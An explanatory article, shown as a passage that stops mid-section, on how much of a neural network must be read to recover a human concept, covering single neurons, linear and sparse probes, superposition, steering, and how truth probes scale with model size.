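# How Much of a Neural Network Must Be Read to Recover One Human Concept

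## What it means to read a concept out of a network

A neural network is a large collection of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Training sets the weights using examples. To translate, write or classify, a network relies on properties of the input, such as whether a passage is in French, a noun is plural or a statement is false. Such a property is a *concept* if a person can name it and label examples of it. Nobody assigns concepts to known places in the network, so researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) have to search for them.

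Reading a concept out of a network means using numbers inside the network to compute a quantity that tracks whether the concept is present. This can take anywhere from one number to a weighted sum of thousands. How many it takes depends partly on the network and partly on what people mean by "read" and "how much".

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers. *Parameters*, mostly connection weights, stay the same for every input once training ends. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes the influence of one unit on another as the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. In the most common design, a unit adds up these weighted influences and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A popular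 choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form a vector.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which its layers then update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. The stream after any given layer is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands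 in large ones.

The *neurons* are the units inside the MLP parts, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions have written to it.

A neuron's activation goes through its own nonlinearity, which makes the neuron a special axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for such cases, which is why the coordinates of the stream are not called neurons. In theory, the stream has no comparable axes, because one could rotate it, rotate the weights that read from or write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In trained transformers, however, the coordinates turn out to be somewhat special, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes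 this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately.

### Reading a direction

Since no coordinate of the stream has a built-in meaning, researchers look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of activations. They read a direction by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the products, an operation called the dot product. If three activations are 2, −1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, 0 and 1, the reading is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the claim that a concept sits in one neuron is a narrower version of the claim that it sits along a direction.

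A *linear probe* is a direction fitted to labelled examples. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use a typical setup in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They run the model on texts with and without a concept and record the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token after a chosen layer. The probe is a vector $w$, and each text's score is the dot product $w \cdot h$. The simplest candidate for $w$ is the mean difference, which is the average $h$ for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. They evaluate the probe on held-out texts using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

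High scores can be misleading, since a probe for nouns may do well by memorizing which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word type a random label and trains a probe to predict those labels. If a probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score mostly reflects its capacity to memorize.

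### One unit or many

The question of whether a concept has its own unit is older than language models. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme local if it uses one computing element for each thing it represents. In a distributed scheme, each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many things. Smolensky made the distributed version a founding hypothesis of his approach to the mind. The two schemes can coexist in an arrangement that Hinton and colleagues described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They expected different modules for, say, mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module.

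Hinton and colleagues argued that spreading a representation across many units is efficient. Suppose $n$ on-off units have to record the position of a point in a space of $k$ dimensions. If each unit covers its own small zone, with no overlap, accuracy grows only with the $k$th root of $n$. If the units instead have large, overlapping circular zones of radius $r$, each unit is less precise, but the set of active units locates the point more accurately, and accuracy grows as $n r^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. Hinton and colleagues note that this works only if few points are present at once, because in a crowded space many different arrangements produce the same pattern of activity.

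The best-known candidates for local representation are "concept cells" in the human brain. Researchers found them by recording from single cells in epilepsy patients, in whom surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to locate the source of seizures. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews these cells. One fires for different photographs of Jennifer Aniston and for her written and spoken name. Context hardly changes the cells' responses. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, 97% of the responding neurons kept the same response when the person or place appeared in a different story, and 100% did so during recall.

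Even here, cells and concepts do not match one to one. A cell that fired for the actor Mr. T also fired for Dolph Lundgren, though not for Sylvester Stallone, who appeared in the *Rocky* films with both. Arruda and Quian Quiroga interpret this as a learned association. A rival group explains some of these responses by visual similarity, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider its evidence weak because it used one trial per picture and a lenient threshold. They also think a whole assembly of cells encodes each person, so an experimenter who can read "Jennifer Aniston" from one cell has not found the only cell involved.

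### Polysemanticity and superposition

A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. One explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others.

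Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, although people often treat the two as the same thing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons store one concept each, and the concepts' directions are then rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions remain perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers everything. Training can also produce shared neurons by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights aligned several features with one neuron, and further training reinforced the overlap even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

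The reverse inference, from superposition to polysemanticity, is sound, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains using the pigeonhole principle. If a layer of $n$ neurons represents more than $n$ concepts, there aren't enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so some neurons must be polysemantic. The argument doesn't identify which ones, and a few concepts may still have dedicated neurons.

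A network can fit in more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other, and a case small enough to work out by hand shows when a network can tolerate the interference.

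### Three concepts on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, whose activations can, for simplicity, be negative as well as positive. The layer has to represent three concepts: French text, computer code and legal contracts. Each concept has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120° apart: French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and contract is (−0.5, −0.87). Shi and colleagues use this triangle as a worked example. When a concept is present, the layer adds its direction to the activations. To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction and set any negative result to zero.

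| Present in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B | French reading | Code reading | Contract reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contract | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, the readings are exact. There is some interference (French text gives a raw reading of −0.5 for code), but it is negative, so the cutoff removes it. When two concepts are present, both readings drop to half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as for a text with none of them, so no reader of that layer can tell the two cases apart.

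Whether this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each of the three concepts appears independently in 1% of texts. Of the texts that contain at least one concept, 99% contain exactly one, which is recovered perfectly. In 1%, the concepts are recovered at half strength, and in about one in 30,000 they are not recovered at all. If each concept appears in half of all texts, recovery is perfect in only 43% of the texts with any concept and fails completely in 14%.

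In general, reading concept $i$ with a vector $v_i$ gives

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $f_j$ is how strongly it is present. The first term is the signal and the sum is cross-talk. No arrangement abolishes the overlaps once concepts outnumber dimensions: for $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least $d(d-m)/m$. For three in two dimensions that is 1.5, and the triangle hits it exactly (six pairs at 0.25 each).

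Training produces such arrangements without anyone specifying them, at least in very small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress lists of artificial features into fewer numbers and then restore them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when features were usually nonzero. When they were rarely nonzero, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Training also reduced the risk shown in the triangle above. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where there was room, while those that rarely occurred together shared space. Whether large language models use the same geometry is much less clear, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

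When a single neuron represents two concepts, one as +1 and the other as −1, a reader with a cutoff at zero gets arbitrarily close to perfect as the concepts become rarer. Shi and colleagues calculate that a purely linear reader never explains more than half the variance of either concept, however rare they are. So a mediocre linear probe does not prove that a concept is missing.

### Decoding, isolating, controlling

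"We found the concept in the network" can mean at least three things. To *decode* a concept is to predict from activations whether it is present. To *isolate* it is to find units that carry it and little else. To *control* it is to change the network's behaviour in the expected way by changing those units. (Shi and colleagues divide the ground more finely, into six levels, and caution that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications.)

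A probe can decode a concept without isolating the neurons that carry it, because it uses any signal that improves its prediction. For example, if neuron A carries a concept plus an irrelevant signal, such as the length of the text, and neuron B carries only the length, the best probe is A minus B, which cancels the length and leaves the concept. B gets as much weight as A, although B on its own holds no information about the concept. Using the largest weights to locate the concept would therefore wrongly include B.

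The same example shows why a probe's direction can be a poor one for steering. The two classes differ only along A, so steering should push along A. Pushing along the probe's direction, A minus B, also disturbs the network's record of length. Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared a range of directions, from a probe that corrects for irrelevant variation to the plain mean difference, and held the side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing.

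Superposition makes control even harder because pushing along one concept's direction also changes the readings of others, as *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) notes. In the triangle, if a text is only code, pushing one unit along the French direction lowers its code reading from 1 to 0.5.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested one concept at all three strengths. They gave Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional stream, questions on 50 real things and 50 invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). The model often made up an answer, but a linear probe separated real from invented perfectly from layer 5 on. A single neuron in layer 15 had 88% accuracy. One latent, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, fired for 88% of the invented names and none of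 the real ones, which is a decent case of isolation.

None of these detectors gave control over the model's behaviour. Amplifying the latent up to fifty times produced no more refusals to answer, and switching off the 500 most discriminating neurons in layer 15 changed nothing. Adding the mean-difference direction, itself a perfect detector, made the model fabricate more. The direction that did produce refusals lay about 83° away from the detector built from the model's output vocabulary. The model may still use the signal, because other layers may hold copies that survive the loss of 500 neurons in one. However, for a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code-formatting marks, a single direction both detected the wrapping and removed it in every test.

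A direction can also steer a model without being a good way to detect the concept. The refusal direction in that study was a weak detector, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites "function vectors" that steer a model but do not decode. There are also stricter tests of control than pushing on the activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) copies part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then checks that the output changes as a simple, human-readable model of the task predicts.

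### Three amounts

"How much of the network" is just as ambiguous, and the possible answers can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same concept.

One measure of how much of a network must be read is how much the network has to compute. Because the residual stream is a running sum, getting the vector at a middle layer requires running every layer before it. Sadeghi and Becker read LLaMA-3.1-8B after layer 14, counting from zero, so 15 of its 32 layers have to process the text to yield one score. Running these layers adds no computation for someone monitoring a model that is already processing the text, but it is most of the computation for someone who only wants to sort an archive by sentiment.

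Another measure is the number of activations a person or program has to *inspect*. Gemma 2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 values per token after each layer, or about 60,000 over all 26 layers. A probe on one layer uses about 4% of those. A neuron is one activation. A latent is also a single number, but computing it takes a weighted sum over the activations of an entire layer, so it requires inspecting as many activations as a probe does.

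Finally, finding the place to look takes labels, computing time and failed attempts. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 labelled reviews for sentiment and later tested ten depths in each model to check their choice of layer. Averaged over concepts, their layer's AUC was within 0.004 of the best layer's. A search for a single good neuron has more candidates to consider, about 240,000 in Gemma 2-2B if it has the usual four neurons per dimension.

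For the invented names that Galeone and colleagues studied, the three amounts come out like this:

| Reading | Compute | Inspect | Find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Layers up to 5 | 2,304 activations | 100 labelled questions, one probe per layer tried | AUC 1.000 |
| One neuron | Layers up to 15 | 1 activation | A search over up to 240,000 neurons | 88% accuracy |
| One latent | Layers up to 22 | A whole layer's activations, combined into one number | Training the dictionary, then searching it | Fires for 88% of invented names, 0% of real ones |

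The neuron wins by a factor of 2,304 on inspection and loses on everything else.

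## French text and "social security" in single neurons

Invented names are just one concept in one model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) counted neurons for more than 100 concepts, from parts of speech and programming languages to whether a person named in the text is still alive. They used seven models from Pythia, a series that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The seven range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The models are small by current standards, but researchers still use the method.

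### Choosing the k neurons

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe that can use at most $k$ neurons from one layer. Gurnee and colleagues lowered $k$ from 256 to 1 and measured how much the probe's performance fell. If one neuron does nearly as well as 256, the layer holds the concept in a concentrated form.

The hard part is choosing which neurons to use. A layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 of them, so there are about 92 billion possible sets of three. The fastest method scores each neuron separately, by how much its mean activation differs between examples with and without the concept. It then fits a probe on the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, using logistic regression, a standard way to fit a yes-or-no classifier. For the sweep from 256 neurons to 1, the team used a slower method that fits a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, refits and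 repeats. For small $k$ they also tried an optimizer that can prove it has found the best set, but it only searched 50 preselected neurons and often hit its one-minute limit.

They scored the probes with F1, which combines two numbers. *Precision* is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

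Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are French, and a neuron's activation passes the cutoff on 120 texts, 90 of them French. Precision is then 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82.

The selection method made little difference. Averaged over models and concepts, the single neuron chosen by mean difference had an F1 of 0.832, and the one chosen by the optimizer had 0.831. With eight neurons the scores were 0.890 and 0.902, and the optimizer took 53 seconds while mean difference took 0.3. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.573 with one and 0.755 with eight. Information about a typical concept is spread across the layer, so a decent score for eight neurons is weak evidence that those eight have a special connection to the concept.

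Precision and recall are often more informative separately than combined. One neuron in the largest model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. This combination of high recall and low precision suggests that the neuron's concept is broader than the label, or that the neuron is polysemantic. Another neuron fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, so its concept was narrower than "verb".

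### A neuron for French

The French passages and those in eight other languages came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a passage and trained the probe to identify the French passages. A neuron for French nouns would also distinguish those passages, so they then looked at individual tokens. They found neurons that were active on tokens in French text and on little else.

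The middle layers contain similar neurons for programming languages and for types of document, such as US patents. One of their functions seems to be distinguishing uses of the same token. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code.

To test whether a model relies on its French neuron, the team fixed the neuron's activation at zero and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. In the smallest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, the loss on French rose by 0.2%. The effect shrank by a factor of 40 while the number of neurons grew by a factor of 43, but two models are too few to establish a general rule.

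*Learning from Emergence* (2023) describes a similar experiment on three Pythia models and takes the smaller effect as a hint that larger models are less monosemantic. That doesn't follow, because silencing a neuron shows how much the model depends on it, and a neuron can respond only to French even if a dozen others make it dispensable. In that experiment, too, the large increases in loss occurred only on French.

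During training, a neuron can also become selective for a language before the model depends on it much. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed a German neuron through saved copies (checkpoints) of the smallest Pythia model. By checkpoint 13, its activation separated German from English with an F1 of 0.9. Silencing it raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 but by over 10% at checkpoint 100, partly because later neurons that complete common German phrases had come to depend on it. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Silencing most of them had no noticeable effect, and one mattered much more than the rest, so the number of German neurons depends on whether they are counted by F1 or by effect on the loss.

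Even a neuron with a large effect on the loss may not determine which language the model writes in. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language neurons spread through a model, none of which controls the output language alone.

### Three neurons for "social security"

"Social security" means something quite different from "social" and "security" apart, but the model receives it as two tokens and must combine them. Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 such pairs. For each, they collected 2,000 text snippets ending in the pair, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by the second. The probe read the activations at the last token.

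Many single neurons separated word pairs such as "social security" from the wrong pairs almost perfectly, which resembled the result for French, but every wrong pair in the test shared a word with the right one. When the team tried a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

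"Social security" can still be read from three neurons in the same layer. Each fires on "social security" and mostly stays quiet on pairs that contain only one of the words. Each also fires on unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", but those phrases tend not to excite the other two neurons, so adding the three activations helps. For example, if "social security" drives each neuron to 2, and an unrelated phrase drives one neuron to 4 and leaves the others at 0, the sums are 6 and 4. In the actual data, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed.

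Two-token phrases such as "social security" suit superposition unusually well because only one can end at any given token. The readings in the triangle of French, code and contracts went wrong when several concepts were present at once, which never happens with these phrases. French can occur alongside many other concepts, since a French text can be about anything. It also affects the prediction of nearly every token, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this makes it worth a whole neuron.

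Gurnee and colleagues give two arguments that the phrases are represented in superposition, rather than just along directions that don't line up with neurons. There are far more meaningful phrases than neurons, and single neurons in these layers detect the phrases better than random directions do, so the neurons are natural axes. The weights and biases are further evidence, since early-layer neurons tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases (constants added to a neuron's input). This is expected in an idealized model of superposition, where a negative bias suppresses weak, partial matches. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first quarter of the layers uses far more superposition than the rest, but acknowledge that something else could produce the same weights.

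A probe can detect "social security" from three neurons, but more than three may represent it. When neurons were ranked for each compound word, all of the top 50 scored well. Adding neurons also kept increasing the probe's confidence after its yes-or-no answers had stopped improving.

### Athletes, and what "needs k neurons" means

Suppose a one-neuron probe for "athlete" does badly and a five-neuron probe does well. Superposition could explain this, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that other arrangements give the same result. The concept might be a *union* of narrower ones, with separate neurons for baseball players, basketball players and so on. Or it might be a *composition*, an overlap of broader concepts. For example, a model with neurons for living people, women and soccer would gain little from a separate neuron for living female soccer players.

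| Arrangement | One of its neurons, used alone | Neurons active on one example | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | High precision, low recall | Usually one | Rare |
| Composition | High recall, low precision | All | A living male soccer player |
| Superposition | High recall, low precision | Several | An unrelated phrase |

Checking which neurons fire together can identify a union, since a baseball player should activate the baseball neuron but not the others. It doesn't distinguish composition from superposition. Precision and recall don't either, because all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as the parts of a composition would. The false positives are more useful, because in a composition they share part of the concept. These checks don't cover concepts that a model assembles across several layers, which Gurnee and colleagues set aside.

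For athletes, some neurons were specific to one sport, so a union looks likely. But averaging each neuron's activation over the whole vocabulary showed that these neurons responded to anything about the sport, including players' names, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

Even when a union of neurons matches a concept, the network may not have that concept. Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, imagines a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A probe can detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles, although nothing in the network represents red alone. The number of neurons counted then depends on which label the researcher chose.

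Which neurons a sparse probe selects can also be somewhat arbitrary. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the probe leaves one out because it is redundant. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a sparse linear classifier to find neurons associated with made-up answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict made-up answers, and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. However, the classifier had selected representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. A small $k$ therefore shows only that a few neurons are enough to decode a concept.

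For some concepts, even decoding takes many neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. They suspected that the probes were detecting endings the model had not predicted, rather than falsehood.

### Why nobody can certify a French neuron

Proving that a neuron responds only to French requires a definition of French. The neuron fires on French names in texts in other languages, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside code comments. One can treat these cases as errors or as signs that the neuron's concept differs slightly from its label, and the activations alone are not enough to decide which.

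Rare triggers are a worse problem. If a French neuron also fires on a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has a 90% chance of missing it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which are rare among the random tokens used as negative examples.

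The texts that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for the "prime factors" neuron were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only that list would have named the neuron after those words.

More data reduces some of this uncertainty. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, for many common measures of how well a concept matches a neuron, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. But these measures summarize a whole dataset, and a sufficiently rare second meaning barely changes them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for extra meanings directly. Its language-model agents sort a neuron's activations into clusters of meaning and revise the explanation of each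 cluster by checking it against the neuron's behaviour. They found meanings that one-pass explanations had missed. Such a search can show that a neuron is polysemantic, but failing to find a second meaning doesn't prove that the neuron has only one.

### What changes in larger models

On average, larger Pythia models held concepts in fewer neurons, but the average hides quite different patterns. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size, and some of these concepts had a good single neuron only in the larger models. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest properties of the text, such as capitalization, were if anything more concentrated in the smallest models. (Each score is the best over all layers, which slightly favours a model with 32 layers over one with 6.)

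Gurnee and colleagues explain this with two opposing tendencies. If models learn concepts roughly in order of usefulness, a larger model learns more of them and has neurons available for rarer ones. It can also split a concept into several. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" then needs more neurons in the larger model.

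Two later studies found different but compatible trends as models grow. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tested 1,000 random neurons from models of several sizes on Gurnee and colleagues' language and code datasets, and found that they became less monosemantic with size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that some neurons become more selective. It compared pairs of independently trained models, of up to 30 billion parameters, on the same 10 million tokens, and looked for pairs of neurons in which each was the other's closest match, called Rosetta neurons. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to a fifth. By a measure based on each neuron's effect on the output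 vocabulary, Rosetta neurons become more selective with size and the others become less selective. The findings are compatible because a random sample of 1,000 neurons would consist mostly of the others.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a budget. Let concept number $r$ have importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly the best neuron isolates it. A network of $N$ neurons then maximizes

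$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean neuron brings less and less. In the solution, concepts up to a cutoff rank get some isolation and the rest get none. The cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than $N$, and the concepts already inside it get cleaner as it moves out. This fits the concepts that gained neurons in Pythia. It leaves out splitting, because the list of concepts is fixed.

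Their best example is a JavaScript neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They ranked functions in several programming languages by this neuron's activation and selected as many from the top as there were JavaScript functions in the collection, which gave an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. Knowing how many functions to select helps the score, but it helped both neurons equally.

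A model's design may matter more than its size. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) applied k-sparse probing to 12 models and 58 concepts. Single neurons inside experts often scored close to the maximum, and the gap between mixture-of-experts and ordinary models was largest at $k = 1$. The advantage was greater in models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found the same advantage for concepts related to personalization.

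Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that a neuron detects examples of the concept that went to other experts. Reading the concept across a whole text would also require reading the router's choices and probably neurons in several experts.

### Ranges of one activation

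A unit shared by several concepts might still be readable if each concept pushes it to a different level. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this on coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. For each concept and coordinate, they computed the mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and assigned the concept the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, one coordinate's activation is near the middle of its range for science and technology news and tends towards the upper end for business stories.

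The ranges were tested by erasing one news topic at a time from Llama. In the second-to-last layer, 30% of the coordinates were set to zero, either always or only when the activation fell in the topic's range. Both methods cut accuracy on the erased topic from 100% to about 7%. Accuracy on the other topics fell to 34% when the coordinates were always zeroed and to 52% when the ranges were used. Using the ranges therefore did less damage to the other topics, but still a lot.

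One reason is that the ranges are wide. If two concepts have the same $\sigma$ and their means are one $\sigma$ apart, their ranges overlap by 80%. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited. This is mostly true in BERT, an older model fine-tuned for these tasks, but in Llama, 28% of the comparisons between news topics and 42% of those between emotions showed an overlap of more than 75%. The method makes each coordinate less ambiguous, but it still needs hundreds of them to erase a topic, so it doesn't reduce how many have to be read.

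## Whether a statement is true, read by probes from small to large models

Gurnee and colleagues found that their probes for falsehood in the Pythia models kept improving until they read about 1,024 neurons. Truth is therefore a natural concept to look for with probes that read a whole layer, or every layer. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained both kinds on 20 models, using 32 to a million labelled examples.

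### The statements

The facts come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object. Wu and Wei chose 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and wrote one sentence template for each. They filled in the template twice per subject, once with the true object and once with a false one. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version has "United States Marine Corps" instead. They call this a *minimal pair*, because the two examples share every word except those that decide the label. The false object is always the right answer for some other subject, so the object alone doesn't reveal the label.

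They built their own data because public safety datasets were too easy. On each of the 14 they could check, a classifier using only which words and word pairs occurred had an AUROC of at least 0.70. On half of them, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.90 with 32 labels.

Wu and Wei tested the probes on 36,000 statements about relations that were absent from the training data. In two of these relations, spelling hints at whether a statement is true. For example, a person's given name usually resembles their full name, and a classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation. Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set, which probably raises all the probes' scores a little.

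The models are *base* models, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Seven are from the Qwen2.5 family and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The other 13 are from Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3.

### Measuring the error

AUROC is another abbreviation for the area under the ROC curve, the measure that Sadeghi and Becker used. For truth, it is the fraction of all possible pairs of one false and one true statement in which the probe gives the false one the higher score. If two false statements score 3 and 1, and two true ones score 2 and 0, the order is right in three of the four pairs (only 1 against 2 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. Wu and Wei report the error $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, which is 0.25 in this example and 0.5 for guessing.

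AUROC compares every true statement in the test set with every false one, not just the two in each minimal pair, so a good probe has to score statements about films and statements about soldiers on a common scale. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but a monitor needs one, and a low error can still mean many false alarms if false statements are rare.

### One layer or all of them

At 7 billion parameters, the simpler probe is linear and reads the 3,584 activations of the residual stream after one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The other probe, CC++, follows a design that Cunningham and colleagues developed for screening conversations. It uses 100,352 weights to read all 28 layers at every token, then smooths the scores along the text and keeps the highest. For a 40-token input, it reads about 4 million activations, 1,120 times as many as the last-token probe.

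With few labels, the last-token probe leads at every size of Qwen2.5, by as much as 0.28 on the 72B model with 32 labels. CC++ overtakes it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the other four (7B and smaller). With a million labels, CC++ leads by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models, so in large models reading every layer at every token gains almost nothing over reading one vector.

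CC++ reads different layers and tokens from the last-token probe, so its lead on smaller models may not be due to the layers. Wu and Wei separately trained a one-layer probe that learned how to weight the last 64 tokens. At 7B with 10,000 labels, this lowered the error by 0.040 compared with reading the last token alone.

The best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the model at every size (layer 19 of 28 at 7B). At 7B with 100,000 labels, using the final layer instead raised the error by 0.049. The last-token probe can therefore skip about the last third of the computation, while CC++ needs all of it. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network of 256 hidden units didn't help, changing the AUROC by −0.001 on average over 13 models.

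### Two laws, and a prediction by hand

With a million labels, the error of CC++ on Qwen2.5 falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Wu and Wei fit a power law to this floor, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

$$E(N) = 0.15\, N^{-0.22}$$

Each doubling of model size multiplies the floor by 0.86. The second law describes how the error falls from 0.5 towards the floor as the number of labels $D$ grows:

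$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{D_0}{D_0 + D}, \qquad D_0 = \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad B = 3{,}400$$

The fraction is 1 with no labels and ½ at $D = D_0$, so $D_0$ is the number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the floor. A model four times as large needs half as many labels.

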